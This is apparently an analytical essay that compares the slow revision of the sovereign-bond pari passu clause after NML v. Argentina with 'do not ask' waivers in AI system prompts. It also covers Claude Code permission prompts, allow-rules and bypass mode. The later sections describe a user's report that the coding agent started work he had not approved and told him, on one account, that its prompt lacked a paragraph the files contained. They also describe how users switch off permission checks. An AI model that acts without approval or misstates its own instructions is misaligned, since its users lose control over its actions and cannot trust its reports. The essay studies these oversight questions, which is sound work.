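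The explanation that held up best came from the sovereign debt lawyer Lee Buchheit and his colleague Jeremiah Pam. When several lenders shared the same collateral, English law gave priority to whoever had lent first. Lenders used the pari passu clause to displace this rule and share equally. On this account, the clause began as an opt-out from a default rule. The contracts are broadly consistent with this, since 24 of the 30 bonds with the clause from before the end of the war were at least arguably secured. For example, Tokyo pledged city revenues for a 1912 railway loan and ranked it equally with a 1906 loan for the same purpose.

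Buchheit and Pam thought the clause moved into unsecured loans in the early 1970s to protect lenders from local laws that let other creditors jump ahead of them, such as a Philippine rule favouring notarised debts. The evidence for this is weaker, because unsecured bonds from the Cape of Good Hope contained the clause in 1899 and most unsecured bonds had it by the 1960s. Around 1980 some drafters began to add that bonds would rank equally "regardless of date of issue", which directly addressed the risk that they would be ranked by date. Most later dropped the phrase.

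The researchers' oldest find was a Bolivian bond from 1871. They expected the lawyers they called to be delighted by it, but none asked for a copy.

### Small changes and a missing correction

Some senior lawyers described their profession as one of copyists, but the clause's wording had been changing since the 1990s. Older clauses promised equal rank, while newer ones often mentioned payment as well, and a few explicitly promised to pay creditors equally. These changes made Elliott's reading easier to argue, and the payment wording became more common after 2000. Bonds under English law increasingly made an exception for debts that have priority under local law, which weakens the clause. In 2005 a committee of eminent British lawyers reported that this exception made no sense in government bonds, but the share of issuers using it rose from 37% in the five years before the report to 44% in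 the five years after.

One government asked its lawyers why its clause contained wording that suited Elliott. They replied in a memorandum that several highly rated governments used similar wording, so it might signal that default was unlikely. It could signal this only if riskier governments avoided it. A chart in Credit Slips' *Argentina's (not so) unusual pari passu clause* shows that nearly half of the sampled bonds from the 2000s had such wording.

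Gulati and Scott concluded in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* that no existing theory of stickiness explained why drafters were so slow to change the pari passu clause. Learning benefits don't explain it, because drafters kept the clause after a ruling that most of them thought was wrong. The cost of drafting doesn't explain it either, because the same market rewrote the much longer collective action clause between late 2001 and mid-2003. The new version let a large majority of bondholders, often 75%, accept new payment terms on behalf of everyone, whereas New York bonds had previously required every holder's consent. Choi, Gulati and Scott point out in *Variation in Boilerplate* (2017) that correcting the pari passu clause would have taken only a few lines.

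Gulati and Scott blamed the economics of large law firms, where the need to complete many deals quickly creates conflicts of interest that individual drafters often can't see. One lawyer complained that the work "used to be a craft, not a business". But the same firms rewrote the collective action clause under the same pressures. Choi and colleagues suggest that lawyers could agree on a new voting rule because everyone understood the old one, while pari passu had no accepted meaning to return to.

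The lawyers interviewed gave four reasons for the delay. Investors might dislike a government that changed its wording alone, and a higher court might still correct the mistake. The officials and bankers who arrange a bond would probably have left their jobs before any default. Finally, clarifying new bonds might weaken the government's position on bonds already on the market. If a government with $20 billion of debt under the old wording clarifies a new $1 billion bond, it protects the $1 billion, but a court might take the change as evidence that the old wording meant something different, which puts the $20 billion at risk.

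The fear of being the only one to change the clause resembles the network-benefits theory Kahan and Klausner described for corporate bonds, so the book's claim that every existing theory failed may be too strong.

### NML v. Argentina

Argentina defaulted in 2001 and persuaded most of its creditors to exchange their bonds in 2005 and 2010. In 2005 it also passed the Padlock Law, which arguably barred the government from settling with holdouts. One holdout, the Elliott company NML Capital, owned bonds with a two-sentence pari passu clause. The first sentence ranked the bonds equally with one another. NML relied on the second, which required Argentina's "payment obligations" to rank at least equally with its other external debt.

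On 7 December 2011 Judge Thomas Griesa of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that Argentina had broken the clause. On 23 February 2012 he barred it from paying the exchanged bonds without also paying NML and the other plaintiffs ratably. FindLaw's *2nd Circuit* puts the amount at stake at $1.33 billion. The federal appeals court in New York affirmed the ruling on 26 October 2012 but asked Griesa to clarify how the injunctions would work, according to Justia's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. The Republic of Argentina* (2012). Jones Day's *In Brief* (2012) reports that he clarified this on 21 November.

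Under Griesa's order, "ratable" payment meant paying each group the same percentage of what it was currently due, though the term could have meant splitting each payment between the two groups. The whole of the defaulted debt was due, while only the next instalment was due on the new bonds. If that instalment was $50 million, Argentina couldn't pay it in full without also paying the holdouts their entire $1.33 billion.

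The appeals court affirmed the revised order on 23 August 2013 and suspended it while Argentina petitioned the Supreme Court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules Against Argentina, Grants Stay for Certiorari Petition*. On 16 June 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Argentina wouldn't pay the holdouts, so it couldn't lawfully pay the creditors who had accepted its offer, and it defaulted again on 30 July 2014. An Atlantic article cited in *Restructuring sovereign debt after NML v Argentina* (2017) blamed 65 words for a $29 billion default.

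### Accident or design

The ruling let researchers test whether governments had chosen their versions of the clause deliberately. Choi and colleagues collected 691 bond offerings that 90 governments made under foreign law from June 2011 to December 2016. If the choices were deliberate, governments with wording like Argentina's should have redrafted it to restore the balance they had wanted, and the rest should have left theirs alone. If the differences were accidental, all the governments should have moved towards one version.

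| Version of the clause | Share of offerings in 2011 | Share of offerings in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds rank equally | 22.6% | 69.4% |
| Bonds rank equally in payment (Argentina's type) | 30.2% | 8.3% |
| Any version with an exception for mandatory local law | 47.2% | 21.5% |

A fourth version, which promised equal payment outright, made up only about 1% of offerings over the whole period.

The move to one version supports the accident theory. The researchers considered whether governments had simply given in to pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which wanted to make holding out harder. They objected that 12 governments had dropped the exception for local law, which should have made them more vulnerable to holdouts. But if those governments also added a sentence denying any duty to pay ratably, as the IMF recommended, they may have given up little protection by dropping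 the exception. Governments might also have valued their old wording but given it up because investors prefer a uniform market.

Until October 2014, only three governments altered the core of the clause. Others changed the documents around it, either by warning investors that a court might adopt the broad reading or by explaining how the government understood the clause. Among governments with wording like Argentina's, 24% added a warning and 19% an explanation. Governments that had recently defaulted were significantly more likely to make such changes, as were clients of the law firms that handled the most deals. For about three years, then, the additions gave investors some information about which borrowers had more reason to fear holdouts.

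In October 2014 the main lawyers and officials met at Columbia Law School, at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Washington, and at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Two of the three researchers had organised the Columbia meeting to find out why the clause hadn't changed, and they acknowledge that the meeting may have helped to change it.

### The 2014 model clause

The International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for the bond market, wrote the replacement. It began consulting its members on its first standard pari passu clause in December 2013 and announced the result on 29 August 2014 (ICMA, 2014). It later issued separate versions for English and New York law. ICMA (2015) said the aim was to reduce the risk that the clause would obstruct future debt restructurings.

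ICMA's *Standard Pari Passu Provision for the Terms and Conditions of Sovereign Notes* (2014) keeps the old promise that the bonds will rank pari passu with the issuer's other unsecured external debt. It adds that the issuer "shall have no obligation to effect equal or rateable payment(s)" and doesn't have to pay its other debts at the same time as these bonds or as a condition of paying them. The drafters could have deleted the original promise, which nobody could explain, but they kept it and stated what it doesn't mean.

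Kazakhstan was an early user of the clarified clause, in a $2.5 billion bond sale in late 2014. GlobalCapital's *Kazakh CAC adoption heralds new era for sovereign debt restructuring* cites an official at a banking trade group who said that 10% of that year's sovereign bonds had used the clause. Ghana, El Salvador and Panama had also adopted it.

The IMF endorsed the change in October 2014, together with enhanced collective action clauses, which let a government restructure several bonds through one vote. The IMF's figures mostly cover the voting clauses, but governments have usually adopted both changes together. The table combines three IMF reports: *Second Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2017), *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019) and *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign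 Debt* (2025).

| Date | New bonds with enhanced voting clauses, by value | All outstanding bonds with them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 85% | 18% |
| September 2017 | 87% | 27% |
| October 2018 | 88% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 98% | 79% |

The first three figures for new bonds start in October 2014, and the last covers bonds issued since June 2020. They leave out further sales of older bonds, which usually keep the old terms. The 2019 report also gives a separate figure for the pari passu disclaimer, which appeared in 86.9% of new issues since October 2014.

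### One text for every borrower

The market replaced several versions of an unclear clause with a clear one that was much the same for every borrower. The only blank in ICMA's text is for the clause number. Some issuers have varied the wording, but IMF staff found that all the modified clauses expressly rejected ratable payment.

An investor who reads the new sentence learns that a holdout creditor can't use the clause to demand a share of other creditors' payments. But the sentence doesn't help the investor tell a cautious borrower from a reckless one, because both use it.

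This uniformity harms investors only if governments want different terms. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Shmuel Leshem have argued that some governments might rationally choose a clause that makes restructuring harder, because it reassures lenders that the government won't default lightly. A few governments had explicitly promised equal payment, including Italy in its New York bonds in 2010. But most governments probably want to avoid ratable payment, and if so, their identical wording reflects a shared preference.

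Even omitting the disclaimer reveals little about a particular borrower. The 2019 report found that euro-area governments generally omitted it, as did Russia and some issuers of sukuk (bonds structured to comply with Islamic law), all under English law. Lawyers explained that English courts were unlikely to follow the New York ruling, so the omission depends more on which courts would interpret the clause than on the borrower's finances.

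In about 2012 or 2013, Russia removed the future tense from part of its pari passu clause, along with a reference to future debts. The clause may therefore describe only how the bonds ranked on the day of issue, leaving Russia free to rank them lower later. But the bonds also treat a continuing failure to rank equally as a default, which suggests a lasting promise. Weidemaier and Gulati (2022), in *Russia's Perplexing Sovereign Bonds*, couldn't tell whether the odd clauses in these bonds were mistakes or clever drafting. Investors can't learn much from unusual wording if they don't know whether the drafter intended it.

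### Whether drafters were slow

Some lawyers thought the New York ruling threatened few governments. In its 2013 opinion, quoted in Mondaq's *Don't Cry for Me Argentine Bondholders*, the appeals court said it was deciding only that "Argentina's extraordinary behavior was a violation of the particular pari passu clause". National Law Review's *Second Circuit Adheres Strictly to Rules* explains that Argentina breached the clause through its official declarations combined with its legislation. A government that simply stopped paying holdouts might not have breached it.

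Griesa supported this view on 22 December 2016, explaining that his injunction had depended on Argentina's misconduct as well as the contract's wording. According to IMF staff, the New York court made clear in 2016 and 2017 that paying some creditors and not others doesn't by itself breach the clause.

But governments deciding whether to redraft in 2012 or 2013 didn't have those later rulings. Credit Slips pointed out that Argentina's wording was common, and that the plaintiffs had an interest in presenting it as unusual so that the case would seem to matter less to other countries. Governments also couldn't be sure which acts a court would find extraordinary.

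How quickly drafters responded depends on the starting point. The model clause appeared within eleven weeks of the Supreme Court declining to hear Argentina's case in June 2014. By July 2015, 85% of new bonds by value had the enhanced voting clauses, usually with the new pari passu wording. But the change came about 14 years after the Brussels ruling.

Waiting to revise the clause made some sense after 2000, because the Brussels court had heard only one side and later cases went both ways. It became harder to defend after October 2012, when New York's federal appeals court adopted a similar reading. In August 2013 the same court said that governments and lenders were free to draft clauses that would avoid the problem, but by the end of September 2014 only three governments had changed the core wording.

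Bond prices give little sign that the fear of moving first was justified. Debt managers the IMF surveyed in March and June 2015 had noticed no clear effect on the price of new bonds. A later study by two IMF economists, covering September 2014 to March 2020, found that the enhanced voting clauses didn't raise borrowing costs. The IMF promoted these clauses, so it had a stake in the result, and its tests can't separate the effect of the pari passu wording from that of the voting clauses that came with it. The tests also cover a period when many governments were switching together, so they can't show what would have happened to one that switched alone in 2003.

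The prices also do not support Bratton's suggestion that a strong clause might make borrowing cheaper in the long run. If investors had valued the broad reading, governments that rejected it should have paid more to borrow. Investors may have thought the wording unimportant, or they may not have read it.

### The bonds still outstanding

New wording applies only to new bonds, so a government that wants to update its old ones has to buy them back or swap them. In October 2016, about $846 billion of the $1.03 trillion in international sovereign bonds lacked the enhanced voting clauses. IMF staff knew of no government that had replaced its bonds early just to update the terms, which they attributed mainly to transaction costs. Old bonds have left the market mostly by maturing.

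According to IMF staff, 21% of outstanding bonds still lacked the enhanced voting clauses in June 2025, and only about half of those were due to mature within ten years. Roughly a tenth of the bonds outstanding in 2025 will therefore remain after mid-2035 with the older voting terms, and many of these probably have the older pari passu wording too. A majority can still often overrule the holdouts, because almost all government bonds have some kind of collective action clause.

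Holdouts have had fewer opportunities in recent defaults. Eight countries completed most of their restructurings with private creditors between 2020 and 2025, and the IMF counted only one holdout case among the bonds. Profit's *IMF highlights advances, complexities in sovereign debt restructuring* identifies it as a Sri Lankan bond due in 2022, which is now in litigation. The voting clauses probably did more to limit holdouts than the pari passu wording, since they bind holdouts directly.

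Bank loans to governments have changed more slowly. In November 2022 trade bodies published model terms for these loans, including a clarified pari passu clause and a voting rule that would let 75% of lenders change payment terms. By 2025 lenders had not adopted the voting rule. IMF staff suggested several possible reasons, including that no major lender had gone first.

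## "Do not ask" instructions in prompting guides and system prompts

Operators who want an AI model to stop asking questions can copy wording from the company that made the model, much as most governments now copy a trade association's pari passu wording into their sovereign bonds. OpenAI published such wording for GPT-5 in 2025 and has since changed its advice.

When little is at stake, any clear sentence from an operator is usually enough to turn off clarifying questions, but Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows.

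### The wording OpenAI supplied

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* uses the term "agentic eagerness" for the balance between acting independently and waiting for guidance, and suggests wording to push it either way. For operators who want fewer clarifying questions, it offers a block of instructions headed "persistence". The block tells the model to keep going until it has fully resolved the user's request, to stop only when it is sure the problem is solved, and never to "stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The last instruction tells the model not to ask anyone to confirm or clarify its assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, act on it and document it for the user afterwards.

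The documentation requirement preserves some of the information a question would have drawn out. A user who reads that the model assumed prices were in dollars can correct the assumption. But the user has to find the mistake, and can do so only after the model has acted.

The block also justifies not asking on the grounds that the model "can always adjust later". That holds for a draft email but not for one already sent. Ayres's proposal to make drafters recite their reasons fails if a form book supplies the reasons too, as OpenAI's block does. An operator who pastes in the block also adopts the claim that mistakes can be fixed later, perhaps without ever checking whether that is true of its own business.

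Immediately below the block, OpenAI advises operators to list safe and unsafe actions and to define when the model may hand control back to the user. A shopping assistant should ask before a payment if it has even slight doubt, but should almost never ask before a search. A coding assistant should be much quicker to ask before deleting files than before searching them.

An operator who followed this advice would write a tailored term. A shop, for example, might require questions before refunds and address changes but not before searches, which would show a reader where mistakes cost the shop money. But OpenAI wrote out the waiver in full and left the operator to draft the exceptions. Pasting the waiver takes seconds, while sorting the tools by risk requires someone who knows the business. Hurried operators will probably copy the waiver and skip the exceptions, though nobody seems to have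 measured how many do.

The same guide includes a template that works in the other direction. It limits the model to two tool calls (uses of outside software, such as a search). A model that needs more time has to report its findings and open questions, and can continue if the user confirms. Like the carrier's two printed prices, a choice between the two templates could sort operators by how much caution they want. However, each template applies one level of caution to a whole task, so neither suits an operator whose task includes both searches and payments.

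The guide also describes how the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, adapted their prompt for GPT-5. They found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps, which slowed down longer tasks. They addressed this partly by describing the product in more detail, including the features that let users undo or reject code. They instructed the model to "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan", but to make the changes and then ask whether the user wants to keep them.

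This is still a broad waiver, but it depends on the product showing users every edit as a proposal they can reject. A hospital that copied the text might be describing a reject button it doesn't have. The user still gets a question, but it comes after the work is finished and can be reviewed.

### How the advice changed

OpenAI's later guides don't repeat the persistence block. The table compares what OpenAI suggests for different uses.

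| Guide | Use | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Long tasks with tools | Never hand back when uncertain; assume, act and document |
| GPT-5 | Quick searches | Stop after two tool calls, report open questions and continue if the user confirms |
| GPT-5.2 | Ambiguous questions | Ask one to three precise questions, or give two or three interpretations with labelled assumptions |
| GPT-5.2 | Interface design | Choose the simplest valid interpretation |
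| GPT-5.2 | Web research | Ask nothing and cover every plausible meaning |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | Ask only if the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk |
| GPT-5.5 | Customer service | If evidence is missing, ask for the smallest missing item |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* gives different advice on ambiguity for different tasks. Its ban on questions suits web research, because a research assistant can answer two readings of a question in one report and add only a little reading time, whereas a payments assistant unsure which of two suppliers to pay can't pay both. For operations such as orders and billing, OpenAI recommends verification steps, but its sample wording has the model restate what it changed only after making the change.

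OpenAI also told developers that most of its GPT-5 advice still applied and that they could reuse the persistence blocks they had written for GPT-5.1. It advised them to switch models without changing the prompt, run their tests, and change the wording only if the results got worse. This is a sound way to find out what the new model does differently, but it also means that a "do not ask" line survives every change of model unless a test catches it, which requires a request ambiguous enough to deserve a question. Bond issuers similarly repeat their last covenants because it's cheaper to leave working text alone.

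OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* changes the advice more sharply. OpenAI now advises operators to keep words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules, and to use decision rules for judgement calls, such as when to ask for clarification. By this standard, "never hand back" is the wrong kind of instruction. OpenAI also warns against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track and the extra wording now gets in the way. The persistence block may therefore have suited GPT-5 but not later models.

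Cursor's makers had already seen a prompt go out of date in this way. They had told older models to be thorough and to use extra tool calls or clarifying questions as needed. GPT-5 was thorough without being told, and on small tasks the instruction made it search repeatedly for things it already knew, so they softened the wording.

The outline that OpenAI suggests for a GPT-5.5 prompt ends with a "Stop rules" section, where the operator should set out when the model should retry, fall back, abstain, ask or stop. To fill it in, the operator has to think about its own business, whereas the standard pari passu text leaves only the clause number blank.

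OpenAI also supplies sample wording that an operator could paste into that blank, telling the model to ask only when missing information would "materially change the answer or create meaningful risk." This rule would suit almost any business, so a reader learns nothing about an operator that uses it. It still works better than a ban on questions, because the model can respond differently to different stakes even when every operator uses the same sentence. The model has to guess what counts as meaningful risk, but an operator could remove the guesswork by adding that any refund over $50 counts.

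Updating a prompt for a new model has also become much easier. OpenAI offers instructions that let its coding agent, Codex, rewrite a project's prompts for GPT-5.5 with a single command. But Codex can work only from what it finds in the project, and an operator may never have written down how much a mistaken refund would matter.

### A user who was watching

Claude Code is a coding agent that Anthropic builds on its own models, so Anthropic is both the developer and the operator. *Proceed Without Asking*, published by July 2026 by a user called elliotmilco, describes a waiver in the agent's instructions. He had spent a week frustrated that the agent kept starting work he hadn't approved and reading too much into his requests. When he looked into why, the agent showed him a paragraph from its system prompt.

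According to the paragraph, the user isn't following the work live and can't reply while it is under way, so a request for permission would only hold it up. The agent should go ahead without asking when an action is reversible and follows from the original request, and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

This waiver is more careful than the GPT-5 block because its text includes the exceptions, so an operator can't copy the waiver without them. Its first claim was false, though, since the user was sitting at his computer and could have answered.

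On his work account, the agent replied that its prompt didn't contain the paragraph. A model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable, so he searched the program's files and found the text in two places. He concluded that the program adds it only under certain settings, which he couldn't identify. On his personal machine, the program added it even though he had chosen the manual setting, under which he expected to approve the agent's actions. He guessed that Anthropic might be leaving the paragraph out for business customers or testing it on some users.

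This is one person's report, and the text's presence in the files doesn't show how many sessions include it. The paragraph would be accurate if the program added it only when nobody was there. But he reports that it also appeared in at least one session where somebody was there, and a model that receives the same sentence in both cases can't tell from it whether anyone is there.

He responded by adding his own rule to the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. The rule states that the user is watching and can answer at any moment, and it requires the agent to refer every technical decision with "more than one defensible resolution" to him, even if the action is reversible. This instruction to ask is broader than the instruction not to ask that it replaced, because almost every choice in programming, including what to call a variable, has more than one defensible answer.

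elliotmilco's rule also quotes the whole of Anthropic's paragraph in order to cancel it. If Anthropic rewrites the paragraph, his file will go on contradicting a text that no longer exists. He called it a temporary patch.

### When nobody is there to answer

Sometimes "nobody can answer you" is both true and useful. A model can't see whether its user has left, so an operator who says so gives it information it couldn't get any other way. Many automated systems have no user to ask. Software sends the model a prompt and other software processes the reply, so a question would go to the next step as if it were the answer.

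If the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, asking is worthwhile when repairing a wrong guess would take more than five times as long as waiting for an answer.

| Time to repair a wrong guess | Expected repair time if the model guesses | User present (2 minutes to answer) | User away until morning (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | Guess | Guess |
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | Ask | Guess |
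| 100 hours | 20 hours | Ask | Wait and ask |

When the user is present, the model should ask if a wrong guess would take more than 10 minutes to repair. When the user is away, it should ask only if the repair would take more than 40 hours. A true statement that nobody is there therefore means the model should guess, not ask, when the repair would take between 10 minutes and 40 hours. If the statement is false, the model guesses in that range when a two-minute conversation would have been the better choice.

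When the user is away, waiting for an answer delays the work longer, but mistakes are no less harmful. An unattended agent that is about to delete something irreplaceable should still wait until the user returns. An operator could tell the model how long an answer will take and let it decide whether to wait.

The example also shows why reversibility is an imperfect test. A model can undo an afternoon's work on the wrong feature, but the user has still lost the afternoon and has to review the changes before rejecting them. elliotmilco's rule, however, would make the agent ask about five-minute mistakes too. Asking about those takes more time than it saves, though he may care more about control over his code than about the lost time.

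A model with a question can sometimes avoid both guessing and stopping. It can put the question aside and work on another part of the task, so it loses less time waiting for an answer. It can also do the work in a way that is easy to undo, as Cursor does by presenting edits as proposals. Neither "never ask" nor "always ask" directs the model to look for these options.

### How common the waiver is

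*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) searched 407 system prompt files for opposing instructions. The files came from four public collections, covered 62 companies and other suppliers, and amounted to about 370 separate documents after allowing for duplicates. In 85 files, or 21%, the study found both language telling the model to ask clarifying questions and language telling it not to. The study doesn't count blanket waivers, but this is a closely related measure.

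They point out that these results don't prove that the two instructions contradict each other. A prompt that forbids questions about formatting but requires questions before a payment would count as one of the 85, and it would be among the more informative prompts in the collection. A prompt whose only instruction about questions is "never ask" wouldn't count. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate how many operators waive questions altogether, and some of the 85 may be among the most carefully drafted prompts.

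In other cases the two instructions do conflict. OpenAI warned that contradictory instructions harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses up its reasoning trying to reconcile them. In OpenAI's invented example, a healthcare company's assistant is told not to schedule an appointment without the patient's recorded consent, but also to give urgent patients the earliest slot that day without contacting them. The assistant can't obey both, and the second instruction rules out calling the patient to get consent.

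Prompts in real products contain clashes too. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided the system prompt of one Claude Code version into 56 blocks and found 21 cases in which they interfered with one another. Mason checked for five kinds of problem, including direct conflict between an order and a prohibition, but others, such as repeated text, are less serious.

Of the 407 prompt files that Patsakis and colleagues studied, 376 were leaked prompts that people had extracted or reconstructed, so some may be incomplete or altered. They could check five of these against prompts that Anthropic had published. On average, 76% of the published wording appeared in the leaked version, but for one model only 38% did. The leaked versions were also 6.6 times as long on average, mostly because of tool instructions.

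The researchers used keyword searches, which can miss a waiver in unusual words. For example, "Make reasonable assumptions and keep going" discourages questions without mentioning them. They also left out files that contained only tool definitions, where some instructions about when to act appear. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) captured the first message that five coding agents sent to their models. In the latest version of Claude Code tested, the system prompt made up 13% of the text and the tool definitions 77%. One tool's description was longer than all the ordinary instructions together and limited the tool's use to cases where a user had explicitly asked for that kind of work.

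Other collections are no better for counting waivers. *Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) gathers about 57,600 prompts from public code but deliberately leaves out agents. Most of its prompts run once inside a larger program, with no conversation in which the model could ask a question.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) studies the files that software projects write to guide coding agents. Of 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 26.3% had such a file. Zarzycki used AI models to label the individual statements, and one label covers rules about permission and escalation (when to involve a human). He doesn't report how many projects have such rules, but he found they were no more common in projects where AI tools had made more of the recent changes. Someone could count the projects from his published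 labels, but would need to check the labels first, because when Zarzycki labelled 60 statements himself, he agreed with the models about the general subject only 43% to 50% of the time.

### Copying between prompts

Patsakis and colleagues also measured how much wording different suppliers' prompts share. For 95 representative prompts, they calculated what share of the five-word sequences in one prompt also appeared in another. These are the highest results between suppliers.

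| Pair | Shared five-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Cline and RooCode | 54% |
| Cline and Tencent's CodeBuddy | 50% |
| Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant | 40% |
| RooCode and Tencent's CodeBuddy | 31% |
| Google and Windsurf | 22% |

The overlap drops quickly after that. RooCode is an acknowledged modification of Cline, and the sentence introducing Tencent's product is the same as theirs except for the name. Literal copying seems confined to a few product families, most of them coding assistants.

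The other prompts may still be similar in substance. The prompts for the coding agents Devin and Amp share almost no wording, but they scored 0.915 on a measure of similar meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Across all pairs of prompts, Patsakis and colleagues found only a weak link between shared words and shared meaning.

Identical wording helped show where contract drafters were pooling, but it is a poorer guide for prompts. Bond lawyers keep the exact words because courts have interpreted them and investors recognise them, while a model will usually act on a paraphrase. A hundred operators could each tell their models not to ask, all in different words, and a text comparison would find no copying even though the waiver was the same.

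Shared wording also disappears quickly. Paixão and colleagues followed 1,886 releases of five coding agents up to August 2026. In June 2025, 87% of the text segments in one agent, OpenCode, matched Claude Code's. Later that year, up to 90% matched Codex's. By August 2026, at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in none of the other four. Corporate bond covenants change much less, and usually score the same as those in the company's previous bond. Prompts are easier to revise because the maker can release a new version at any time, and no existing investor holds it to the old one.

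For many releases, Anthropic instructed Claude Code not to add any comments to code unless asked. After several changes, the instruction was to match the amount of commenting already in the project. Anthropic had replaced a blanket rule with one that depends on the circumstances, much as OpenAI did with its advice about questions.

For the four agents whose development records are public, Paixão and colleagues found that only 48% of the changes came with an explanation of why the instructions themselves had changed. Developers gave a reason for altering the text on permissions and hard-to-reverse actions in 24 cases, and safety was the reason in only two. More often, they wanted to correct the model's behaviour. One such correction, to another part of Google's agent, stopped it from changing files when a user had only asked a question.

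Full-time teams work on these five agents, which may be why their prompts change so often. The project files that Zarzycki studied are probably closer to what an ordinary operator writes. These files also share little text across owners. Only 3.4% of projects had a paragraph that also appeared in the files of at least two others, although 11.5% still had the opening line that Claude Code inserts when it generates the file. Most files had changed since their creation, but 74% of the instructions in a typical project gave no reason. Someone who finds an unexplained "do not ask" in such a file can't tell whether the writer thought it through or added it in frustration with an older model.

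Projects that keep several instruction files can also give agents inconsistent guidance. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections from files in the same project and found that the guidance diverged in 16.1% of them. Dawarich, a location-history application, told agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier in one file and with a different program in another. Coding agents don't all read the same file, so if a project banned questions in one file and required them in another, whether the agent asked would depend on which product the developer used.

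## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is the agent whose hidden "nobody is watching" paragraph elliotmilco complained about. Until August 2026, it stopped by default before most actions that would edit a file, run a command or reach the network, and waited for the user to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called these settings "purposefully conservative". Anthropic can see how people use the product, so it could count their replies to these prompts. Such counts are hard to find for most contract clauses.

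A permission prompt shows the user one proposed action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the proposed action is to run a project's tests with `npm test`. The user can say yes, say yes and stop further prompts about that command, or say no.

The permission prompt works much like a penalty default. It delays the work, and a user who knows which commands are safe in a project can avoid the delay by writing them down, which gives the agent information it lacked. Anthropic's stated aim was safety, so the prompts wouldn't meet Adler's narrower definition, but they put users under the same pressure to share what they know.

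### Four ways out

| Way out | What the user does | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Approving by habit | Answers yes without reading | One action |
| "Don't ask again" | Picks that answer on the prompt | One kind of command, in that project, from then on |
| Allow-rule | Writes a line in a settings file | Anything from one exact command to every command |
| Bypass mode | Starts the program with a special flag | Nearly everything |

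A user who approves by habit leaves the default in place without making a considered decision. Users can attach a comment for the agent explaining a plain yes or no, but the answers that save a standing rule don't accept comments.

Allow-rules vary most in how much they reveal. Claude Code runs commands through a program called Bash, and the rule `Bash(npm test)` permits one exact command. `Bash(git log *)` permits any command that starts with `git log`, and `Bash(*)` permits every command. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` permits any Python program, which can do almost anything, so Anthropic treats the rule as equivalent to permitting everything.

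Bypass mode has an altering rule of the kind Ayres called a password. The flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so anyone who types it sees a warning. The first time, Claude Code also asks the user to accept responsibility for whatever happens. It records the acceptance and doesn't ask again, much as Outlook stopped asking about attachments once a user had unticked the box. A few prompts still appear after that, such as the one before a command that would delete the user's home directory. Turning that one off requires a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously".

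Broad rules save users more time than narrow ones. Suppose each prompt takes a user ten seconds and each rule takes a minute to write. A narrow rule saves time only if the agent uses that command more than six times, so rules for rare commands aren't worth writing and the prompts for them keep coming. A rule that permits everything also takes a minute to write, but it saves time from the seventh prompt of any kind.

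*Stop asking me* (2026) describes a developer's templates with more than 80 specific rules, which didn't stop the prompts. Claude Code often chains several commands on one line, and by this account it asked about the whole line even when the rules covered every part. The developer spent a week testing different spellings before giving up. Anthropic's documentation now says that the program checks each part of a chained command separately, so the same templates might work better today.

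### What users did

Anthropic published most of its figures in August 2026, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users with a hand-made allow-rule for Bash (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a Bash command | 62% |
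| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported a 93% approval rate, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% in less than five months. Anthropic doesn't explain the fall. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent's commands may have improved.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concerned routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a user who read every one might still approve nearly all of them. But users had already turned off prompts for many of the commands they would always approve, and those who trusted the agent most had stopped seeing prompts altogether. Both should have lowered the approval rate for the remaining prompts.

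The allow-rules are better evidence of pooling, because users had to choose their wording. Anthropic says that 5% allow any Bash command and that "another 43%" have rules like the Python one, but it doesn't say what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, the more natural reading, then only about 1.5% of users had hand-made rules that were all narrow. If they are shares of the people with hand-made rules, about 24% of all users had a broad one. Either way, many users with different projects and different things to lose had written rules that in effect allowed any command. The share of users with hand-made rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

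The 62% figure is less informative because it combines the narrowest standing opt-out with the broadest. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` counts the same as someone who bypasses every check. The 25% figure counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

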